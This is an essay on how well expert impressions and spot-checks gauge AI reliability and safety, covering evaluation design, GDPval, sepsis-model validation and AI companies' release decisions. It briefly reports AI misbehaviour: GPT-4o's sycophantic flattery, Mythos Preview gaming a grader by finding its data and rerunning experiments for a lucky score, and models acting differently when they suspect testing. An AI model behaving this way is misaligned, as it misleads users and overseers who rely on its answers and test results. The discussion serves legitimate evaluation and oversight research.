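People predicted their own speed well but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. The actual time saving was small and not statistically significant, and AI made people ten seconds slower on the easier tasks. People spent much of the time writing the prompt, even though they copied 41% of prompts straight from the instructions.

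Trying the AI didn't correct the belief. In another experiment, participants first did two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who had used AI were then more likely to choose it for easy tasks (44.5% against 27.7%), and were more wrong about how much time it saved. Some spot-checks include only about two tasks, so a person could finish one with a less accurate opinion of the AI than before.

Both this study and METR's first trial concern perceived benefit, which is related to reliability but different from it. A chatbot that always adds 27 and 56 correctly can still waste the time of someone who could have done the sum themselves, and an unreliable one can save time if its mistakes are quick to spot. The programmers in the first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code, so they noticed that it often failed. They still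 thought it had helped. They misjudged how much time the checking and repair took in total, so the difference between 20% faster and 19% slower can't be used to calculate how much people overstate reliability.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have compared professionals' informal verdicts on an AI with a large test of the same system on the same kind of work. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that collected both survey answers and experimental results on the same measure from the same people. That trial measured speed.

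In a direct comparison, several dozen professionals would first test a current model as they normally do, with their own questions. They would save every answer and mark it as acceptable or not, then state how often they expect the model to fail in their work. In the same week, the researchers would give the same version a random sample of tasks from the professionals' files. About 270 tasks would be enough to measure a 7% failure rate to within three percentage points. A panel of specialists would mark the model's answers to these tasks without knowing where they came from, and would also mark the answers the professionals had already judged.

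The second round of marking would separate the sources of error. If the tester's and the panel's marks differ for the same answers, the difference comes from misjudged answers. If the panel's marks differ between the tester's questions and the random sample, the difference comes from the choice of questions, apart from chance. On average, the results for the two testers at the tax practice would look like this.

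| | Own questions, tester's marks | Own questions, panel's marks | Random sample, panel's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with trick questions | 78% | 78% | 93% |
| Casual colleague | 97.5% | 95% | 93% |

Marking the answers would be the hard part. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) is a useful template, because specialists compared answers to real clinical questions, shown in random order, without knowing which AI had written them. It also shows the risk of using language models as a cheaper panel. The language models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI was best but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its overall ranking was slightly negatively correlated with the specialists'.

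Specialists can disagree too. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated AI-written research plans, and two experts' scores for the same plan typically differed by more than the improvement the study was designed to detect. The paper recommends more raters, training with worked examples and a procedure for settling disagreements. Asking a narrow question, such as whether a tax answer would lead the client to pay the wrong amount, should also produce more agreement than asking for an overall quality score.

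### Which direction to expect

Until someone runs such a study, readers have to infer whether a particular spot-check overstates or understates reliability from how the tester carried it out. Overstating reliability is probably the more dangerous mistake. In a mathematical model by Qi and Wang, a worker divides limited effort among many projects. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and results can get worse over some range as the AI improves. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits as it improves, but more slowly. The model leaves out people who give up on AI and so gain nothing from its improvements.

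The table gives the likely direction of error when one condition dominates. Several conditions often apply at once, and their errors may then cancel out or add up.

| Condition | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many trick questions, answers easy to check | Understates | The questions are harder than real work |
| Routine questions only, answers hard to check | Overstates | Hard tasks are missing and errors go unnoticed |
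| Many trick questions, answers hard to check | Either | The two errors work against each other |
| Typical questions, a strict tester and an AI that is usually right | Understates | Right answers marked wrong outnumber missed errors |
| A few typical questions and no failures | Overstates, especially for rare, serious failures | The sample is too small to contain them |
| An early failure, after which the tester stops | Understates | No later successes correct the impression |
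| An old or free version | Usually understates the current one | The product has improved since |
| Results on one kind of task applied to another | Either | Human difficulty is a poor guide to an AI's weaknesses |
| A judgement based on how fast the work felt | Overstates the benefit, at least in the studies above | People overlook time spent on prompting, checking and repair |

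## How should an organisation test an AI before adopting it?

An organisation can err by trusting an unreliable AI tool or by turning down a useful one. The first mistake is easier to see. Pan and colleagues mention a 2025 case in which Deloitte Australia gave the government a report that cited nonexistent works and misquoted a court, apparently because of AI errors. When a firm turns down a useful tool, its staff go on spending an afternoon on work that could have taken an hour, and nobody finds out that the decision was wrong. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to which mistake does more harm, and an organisation has to work that out for its own tasks.

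### When is a tool worth using?

Suppose a tax practice is thinking of letting a chatbot draft replies to clients. Let p be the chance that a draft is right, B the benefit of a right draft, L the loss from a wrong one that nobody notices, d the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer catches, and v the cost of reviewing a draft. The average value of a draft is then

pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − v

The practice should use the chatbot if this is positive, which happens when p is above ((1 − d)L + v)/((1 − d)L + B).

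Suppose a correct draft saves $10 of someone's time and an unnoticed mistake costs $200. If staff send drafts without checking them, d and v are zero, and the chatbot has to be right more than 95% of the time. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of the mistakes, 84% is enough. The table adds a reviewer who catches only a third of mistakes, as the physicians did with AI-drafted messages in Biro's experiment.

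| Review | Success rate needed | Average value of a draft if the chatbot is right 93% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | −$4.70 |
| Costs $2, catches a third of mistakes | 94.4% | −$2.03 |
| Costs $2, catches 80% of mistakes | 84.0% | +$4.50 |

So whether this chatbot is worth having depends on the reviewer, and a practice that has never measured d can't tell which row applies to it. It could measure d by planting a few mistakes in drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

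The rule simplifies by assuming that staff would otherwise make no mistakes. If they do make some, a less accurate chatbot could still be worth using. The rule also ignores correct drafts that a reviewer wrongly rejects. L is probably the biggest difficulty, because it is an average. If 99 unnoticed mistakes in 100 cost $50 each and the other one costs $15,000, the average is about $200, and three quarters of that comes from a kind of mistake that a short test will almost certainly not include.

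The practice can also apply the rule separately to each kind of task. The chatbot in the earlier example was right on 95% of ordinary questions and 60% of hard ones. With the careful reviewer, an ordinary draft is worth $5.50 and a hard one loses $12, so the practice should keep the hard questions for its staff, if the staff can recognise them in time. People don't always divide work this way. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a third of those who worked with the human-like AI ended up giving it all the work.

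### How many tasks are enough?

By the formula for runs without a failure, a chatbot must complete 62 tasks without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it is right more than 95.2% of the time, and 18 to show that it is right more than 84% of the time. But a test that allows no failures also rejects many good tools. A chatbot that is right 93% of the time, well above the 84% the practice needs, has only a 27% chance of completing 18 tasks without a mistake.

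A longer test can allow a few failures and still keep out bad tools. In every row of the table below, a chatbot that is right 84% of the time or less has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Tasks | Failures allowed | Chance that the 93% chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 27% |
| 28 | 1 | 41% |
| 50 | 3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9 | 84% |

About 100 tasks is a sensible number for this decision. With 18, the practice would reject a useful tool nearly three times in four.

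### Running a structured expert evaluation

Structured expert evaluation means expert judgement gathered under fixed rules. At the tax practice, it could go like this.

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the past year's files and remove the clients' details. Nobody should swap a question for a more interesting one. Keep the wording that staff would really use, since Itzhak and colleagues found that rewriting prompts for a particular user can change which model wins.
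2. Write the criteria before anyone sees an answer. A draft might fail if it would lead the client to pay the wrong amount, miss a deadline or lose a relief. Record how serious each failure is as well.
3. Run every question once, and run 20 of them five times. The single runs give the failure rate, and the repeats show whether the chatbot keeps failing on the same questions.
4. Mix the chatbot's answers with answers that staff wrote, put them all in the same format, and give them in random order to at least two experts who work separately. The staff answers help to hide which ones came from the AI, and they show how often the practice itself gets things wrong.
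5. Compare the experts' marks before they discuss them. If they disagree because a criterion is vague, rewrite it and mark again. A third expert can settle the rest.
6. Write down the date, the product and plan, the model's name, the settings, the full prompt and any tools, such as a document search.
7. Test again after an update. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a change affects, whether somebody has changed the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow, because the old results may no longer apply.

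The fourth step needs some care. An expert who recognises the chatbot's style will know which answers it wrote. Reformatting also hides whether the chatbot can produce a presentable letter, so if presentation matters, the practice can mark it separately afterwards.

### What research on job interviews suggests

Psychologists have studied how well job interviews predict performance. In an unstructured interview, a manager asks whatever comes to mind and forms an impression. In a structured one, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a set scale. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimated the average correlation with later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

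People also seem not to notice when an interview is uninformative. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted other students' grades from background information such as past grades. Those who also interviewed the other student predicted less accurately. Some interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule, but their interviewers felt just as confident in their impressions as the other interviewers did.

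An AI spot-check is much like an unstructured interview, because the tester makes up the questions and changes the standard along the way. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites work going back to 1954 in which simple mechanical rules often outperformed clinicians' unstructured judgement. It concludes that expertise is most reliable when experts turn it into explicit procedures. The same findings could also mean that a simple rule can replace the expert for some decisions.

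Spot-checking a chatbot differs from interviewing a job candidate in several ways. It is closer to a trial shift, because the chatbot does some of the work, while a candidate mostly talks about it. A lawyer who sees a wrong tax rate has direct evidence of a failure, unlike an interviewer who dislikes a candidate's handshake. A structured test is also easier to run on an AI than on a person, because the AI can be asked the same question five times without remembering the earlier attempts. However, the chatbot in use in October may not be the same as the one tested in May, whereas an employee is still the same person.

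The two correlations also describe how well interviews rank candidates. A tax practice needs a failure rate, which a ranking can't provide. The research is a good reason to fix the questions and criteria in advance, but 0.42 and 0.19 don't measure the accuracy of structured and informal tests of AI.

### Do the experts agree?

If another qualified expert would have given different marks, the result of an evaluation depends as much on the marker as on the AI. Simple percentages overstate agreement between markers because some of it happens by chance. Two experts who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, and is 1 when markers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. If two experts each passed 90% of answers and gave the same mark on 90% of all answers, alpha would be about 0.44.

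Goldfarb and colleagues, most of whom work at Forum AI, used alpha to develop automated judges of AI answers about the news. Senior experts marked sample answers and explained their reasoning, and a small team turned the explanations into written criteria. Other experts then applied the criteria without seeing each other's marks. If alpha was below 0.67, the team looked for ambiguities and revised the criteria.

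On examples held back for the final test, alpha was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, 0.72 for whether the answer was politically neutral, 0.69 for whether a state controlled the source, and 0.65 for which way a slanted answer leaned. These figures are rough because the tests had only about 100 to 160 items. The true value behind the 0.69 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.83, so this criterion may not have met the target.

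The team then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the experts' marks. To see whether the experts had been necessary, they also asked two AI coding agents to write their own criteria. On spotting bad sources, the adjusted judge's agreement with the experts was 0.79 on another scale that corrects for chance, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' versions. The comparison is rather unfair to the agents, which never saw any expert marks and had only one chance to revise. Their low scores partly reflect not having the panel's definition of a bad source. When the adjusted judge scored the sourcing of whole answers, its scores correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'.

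A firm with thousands of answers to mark could still use this approach by having its experts mark 100 of them and checking an AI judge against those marks before letting it mark the rest. Checking that several AI judges agree with each other isn't enough, because they could share blind spots. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), any two of three AI judges gave the same verdict on 72% to 77% of comparisons between an AI's work and an expert's, but they could have been wrong in the same way. Goldfarb and colleagues also keep about 65% of their test questions the same between rounds, so that results stay comparable, and replace the others as the subject changes.

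### GDPval, a large blind comparison

OpenAI's *GDPval* applies many of these steps on a large scale. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, with an average of 14 years' experience. The professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied the files needed to do them. An average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation judged whether an AI's work or a professional's was better, or whether the two tied, without being told which was which. Each model did each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

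Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original test, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). A later table in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Work can lose to a professional's and still be good enough, so these percentages aren't success rates. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 work that had lost. The experts rated about half of it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of cases they preferred GPT-5's version. They judged about 29% unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. If success means work that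 is fit for use, and everything that didn't lose was fit for use, its success rate was about 82%. Before applying the decision rule, a firm has to decide whether p means the win rate or the share of work that is fit for use.

GDPval also shows how much checking can reduce the benefit of using AI. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reports that models can do the tasks about 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, counting only computing time and cost. Patwardhan and colleagues then added the time an expert would need to review the AI's work and redo it if it wasn't good enough.

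| Model | Win rate | Speed without review | Speed with one try, review and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times faster | 0.87 times (slower) |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times faster | 1.08 times faster |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times faster | 1.12 times faster |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes the expert redoes all AI work judged worse than a professional's, even if it was usable. The calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which would make the results worse. Newer models beat professionals much more often, so they should save more time than the table shows.

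GDPval has weaknesses that a smaller evaluation could share. Two experts who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one of them called a tie. When a model wins about half its comparisons, guessing would produce roughly 50% agreement, so 71% corresponds to an alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, of perhaps 0.4. Patwardhan and colleagues say that measures like alpha suit their three-way marks less well, although alpha can handle ordered marks. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It did worse when grading OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it was itself based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own answers.

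The grading wasn't completely blind either, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat layout swayed the graders, since Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every format except plain text. That is plausible, but a client could also reasonably object to a badly laid out report.

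Brand and Burnham mainly object that every GDPval task comes with exactly the information needed, whereas an office worker has to find it among many other files and conversations. Patwardhan and colleagues tested something close to this by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, and GPT-5 did worse. The choice of tasks matters even more. In February 2026, the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, mostly design and multimedia work, which took people 29 hours on average.

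Developers sometimes stop reporting how their models compare with people. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of GDPval by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA uses an AI judge to compare models' work with each other's, never with a professional's. The resulting Elo ratings, like those used in chess, rank the models but can't show whether any of them is good enough.

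A ranking can still show that an update has made a model worse at a particular task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on this test than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so it would lose about 56% of their direct comparisons. It also took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for the older model. GPT-6 Astra did better on other tests in the same report, so a firm that upgraded because of its general reputation could have got slightly worse documents.

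### Testing on local patients

Hospitals have learned that a tool can work well in one place and badly in another. Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes hospital record systems, released a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021 *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than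 claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not what matters to patients. Results also depended on where the model was tested. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tests outside the company produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

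In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all adjusted it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
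| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because there was no early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time Epic's own figures, from 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. But a hospital still can't copy another hospital's alert threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model also can't make accurate predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count (last row), and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. Nearly a third of Michigan's sepsis patients had no reliable prediction before the illness began.

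The figures may be slightly too good. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. The effect was probably small, since recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

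Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, but note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without doing so. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The second version did better at all four health systems, so some organisations still using the first may be making the less visible mistake of passing up a better tool. Or they may have reasons for keeping it that the study didn't examine.

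The researchers wanted to run both versions silently, with nobody acting on the results, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. A tax practice can run a silent test more easily. For a month, the chatbot drafts a reply to every client question while staff answer as usual without looking at the drafts. This gives the practice a fair sample of its current work, with a human answer to compare against each draft, and puts no client at risk.

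### When is a spot-check enough?

Structured evaluation takes a lot of expert time. GDPval has 220 tasks, and with three attempts at each task and three graders for each attempt, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model could take about a year of full-time work, or less if graders ranked several models' work together.

The tax practice can manage with far less. If an answer takes 15 minutes to mark, two experts need 50 hours to mark 100 answers, which costs $5,000 at $100 an hour. Repeated runs and staff answers add to that. A practice that sends 5,000 replies a year could gain $22,500 from using the 93% chatbot with a careful reviewer, so the test is well worth the money. A practice that sends 200 could gain only $900, so it would do better to share one evaluation with other small practices that have similar clients.

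For some uses, a spot-check is enough. Suppose the lawyer wants ideas for a newsletter title, where a bad suggestion hurts no more than a good one helps and she needs no separate review. The chatbot then only needs to succeed more than half the time, and five typical requests without a failure are enough to show that with 95% confidence. A spot-check is also a good way to reject a product with an obvious and frequent fault, provided she notes the date and tries the product again after an update.

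A spot-check can also suggest criteria for a full evaluation. The 100 questions should then not include any the lawyer has already tried, because she chose those herself and has seen how the chatbot answers them.

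## How much should safety oversight rest on expert impressions?

AI companies also rely on spot-checks when they decide whether a new model is safe to release. In April 2025 OpenAI gave its testers' impressions too little weight, and in February 2026 Anthropic probably gave its staff's impressions too much.

### An update that "felt" slightly off

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

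OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. It ran fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming and personality. It ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly concerned malicious users. It gave the update to a small number of ordinary users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users (an A/B test). Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks".

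The fixed tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test liked the update. But some of the expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They hadn't named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no pre-launch test for it. The company went with the good test results over the testers' vague complaint, and later described this as "the wrong call".

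The A/B test numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because they were also based on impressions. People often like answers that agree with them, so a model can get high ratings because it is sycophantic. Similar feedback had probably helped cause the problem during training, when developers reward a model for answers that score well on various signals. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. An A/B test based partly on thumbs-up ratings was unlikely to reveal sycophancy that training on such ratings had encouraged.

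After the rollback OpenAI made several commitments.

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before launch.
- Spot-checks count for more in the final decision, and some updates first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.
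- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

This is OpenAI's own account, written within a week of the rollback, so it can't show how well the changes worked. It is also a single case, well known because the testers turned out to be right. OpenAI didn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless, so readers can't tell how much weight their unease deserved.

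### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards a model needs at certain levels of capability. In early 2026, one of these thresholds was the ability to do all the work of a remote entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risks no longer keep up.

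Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold. In one test, the model used experimental supporting software to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold improvement would take an expert about 40 hours. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software.

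Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16. Anthropic used this result in its February risk report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low.

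METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds several faults in the survey, and one of the most serious is the choice of answers. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 45% had to give the same answer. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 30%, the survey would still have reported that nobody believed it, although hardly anyone would call a 30% chance very low.

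METR considers the follow-up conversations a smaller problem, and the summaries it received gave it no reason to suspect strong pressure. Anthropic had a good reason for some of the conversations, because several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view. But checking only the alarming answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. If one of the 11 had misread the question and wrongly answered "unlikely", that mistake would have stayed in the result.

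One of the five never said that the chance was below 50%, but Anthropic counted this person among those who didn't think the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different." METR (2026) considers this a significant error in how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and wrote a second version of its review to allow for the correction.

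The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the stricter safety level that the survey was meant to rule in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rates this as a minor issue, and nobody has tested whether neutral wording would have changed the answers.

METR also doubts that people can judge such things accurately, citing its own trial of programmers who wrongly believed that AI had saved them time. It is especially sceptical about staff who hadn't used the model much. Anthropic had deliberately included such people because its earlier surveys covered only heavy users, whose work might be unusually easy to automate. It acknowledges, though, that people with little experience of a model find it hard to form an informed opinion. Heavy users are arguably the better group to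 ask when the aim is to rule out a danger, because what matters then is what the model could do when used by the most skilled people.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. If they were a random sample of technical staff, Wilson's formula would put the share who would first have answered "likely" or "already" between 14% and 56%. A larger survey would narrow that range, but it would still measure what staff believe, and colleagues who use the same tools and talk to each other can all be wrong in the same way.

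Finally, METR questions whether the threshold is right. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the research direction, it would not have completely replaced the researchers, but research could still speed up enormously. Anthropic also treats AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thinks this is likely correct but says it needs an explicit argument.

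Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed mostly because of outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports that anyone had used Opus 4.6 to automate an important field of research.

That second reason depended on months of public use, so Anthropic couldn't have used it when deciding whether to release the model. A company also can't use it for a model it keeps for its own staff. METR published the review in May, a month after Anthropic described a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover.

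Underrating a model is also a more serious mistake in safety oversight. If the tax lawyer underrates a chatbot, she wastes some time. If a company's safety argument is that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, underrating the model could lead the company to miss a real danger. Staff could easily underrate a model after seeing it make errors that no junior colleague would make.

### What came after the survey of 16

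Anthropic had surveyed only seven people about Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Even if all seven had said that the model couldn't do the job, up to 35% of the staff could have disagreed. Surveying 16 people was a modest improvement, since up to 17% of the staff could still have disagreed even if all 16 had given the same answer.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people in the spring of 2026 and didn't question anyone further.

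| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
| Thought it might within three months | 3 ("likely") | 4 (a 50% chance) |
| Share giving either answer | 31% | 28% |
| Result after follow-up | 0, with one answer missing | No follow-up |

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted, yet about the same share of surveyed staff thought it could do a researcher's job. Perhaps the improvement didn't bring the model closer to that threshold. But a survey this small would probably miss even a large change in opinion, so it gives little warning that a model is getting close.

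Anthropic suspected that the figures would have fallen after a clarifying conversation, and described the results as consistent with the model not being able to replace an entry-level researcher. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the results were also consistent with the model being able to do so, and that Anthropic should have asked whether they ruled this out. His logic is right, because results compatible with both answers can't rule out either one.

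The survey had become less important by then because Anthropic had changed the threshold. To meet the new one, a model had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Three other kinds of evidence supported the conclusion that Mythos Preview did not meet it.

The main one was a judgement by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. The company considers this judgement informed but admits that its basis is hard to show to others. In some ways this was a step backwards, since METR could at least count survey answers.

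Anthropic also published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and kept finding errors after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model reran identical code in about 160 further experiments, mostly to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best. Outsiders can judge these examples for themselves, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate the model's limits, so they can't show how often it fails.

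The third was a measure of the pace of progress. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score for each model, then compares how fast its scores have risen recently with how fast they rose before. If progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. It had, but Anthropic decided that something other than AI doing research was the cause. That may be correct, but Anthropic relied on people's judgement to set aside a warning sign in the scores, whereas OpenAI relied on numbers to set aside a concern that people had raised.

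Anthropic based its conclusions about two later models partly on comparisons with earlier ones. It said in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capabilities beyond Mythos Preview, and in June that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance them beyond its more capable models. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work, but any mistake about Mythos Preview would carry over to the others.

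By August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, according to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The question had changed from whether a model could do somebody's job to how much faster the whole company was working. The speedup is closer to the real danger, but it is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast the company would have worked without AI.

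### Should unease be enough to delay a release?

A tester who thinks a model is behaving oddly has usually noticed something real, even if it is harmless. Identifying it may take only a few days. OpenAI could have asked its testers for the conversations that bothered them and compared the old and new models' answers to the same prompts. Because the testers had complained about tone, the company might still have missed the sycophancy, but it would have had a better chance of finding it before launch.

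The main objection is that somebody will dislike almost any update. Suppose ten testers try each update separately, and each tester has a 40% chance of objecting to a harmful update and a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless one.

| The company delays if | Harmful updates delayed | Harmless updates delayed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one tester objects | 99% | 65% |
| At least three testers object | 83% | 7% |

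If one update in ten is harmful, only 15% of the delays under the one-tester rule would concern a harmful update, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Under a three-tester rule, 57% would. These numbers are invented, but a company could work out its own by recording every objection made before launch and what happened afterwards. Testers should also write down their views before discussing them, because otherwise three objections may be one person's opinion repeated.

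Delays can do harm too. Holding back ChatGPT's August 2026 update for a month would have left users with more factual errors. And if any tester can stop a launch, managers under commercial pressure may prefer testers who rarely complain. A time limit would help with the harm from delay, as would a rule that anyone who overrules the testers must record their reasons. Those records would also make it easier to notice if managers overrule the testers every time.

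These objections are good reasons to limit how long an impression can delay a release, but weaker reasons to ignore impressions, especially when a fault could hurt many people before the company can withdraw the model. The investigation should also try to find a way to measure the reported problem, as OpenAI eventually did by adding tests for sycophancy.

### Can impressions show that a model is safe?

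The absence of complaints is much weaker evidence. If ten testers have 50 conversations each, there is a 61% chance that none of them will encounter a fault that appears once in 1,000 conversations. In a million conversations with the public, that fault would appear about 1,000 times. Testers can also see a fault without recognising it, as may have happened with GPT-4o. So favourable impressions aren't enough to establish that a model is safe.

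Defenders of expert judgement can reply that it is sometimes the best method available. Fixed tests need tasks with clear answers, and models now do extremely well on many of those. Opus 4.6 reportedly could not manage a vague, week-long project and lacked the "taste" to find simple solutions. People who work with a model every day are well placed to notice such weaknesses. Anthropic argues that measuring a model's effects on real work could be more accurate than using a fixed set of questions.

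This is a good argument for collecting expert judgement carefully, which the survey of 16 didn't do. METR recommends letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an answer such as "below 1%". It also recommends surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally and reporting how long each person had used the model. Anthropic could go further and ask staff to predict which of next month's tasks the model will complete unaided, then check the predictions over a few months to learn whose impressions to trust.

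Staff can also report specific failures, which are better evidence than their opinions. If a model repeatedly fails at a task that every junior researcher can do, it can't fully replace one. Anthropic found many such tasks when it examined how its staff used Opus 4.6. But a failure may come from the tools around the model. On the code-speed test, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold improvement with Anthropic's standard software and more than twice that with the experimental version. A list of failures therefore shows what a model did with its current tools, and it might do more with better ones.

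Another objection is that the rule is one-sided, because good test scores don't establish safety either. That is true, and OpenAI's fixed tests are an example. People also need to check how a model got its scores. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader used and trained its forecasting model on it. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and a model that suspects this may behave differently. This weakens formal tests and may weaken informal ones too.

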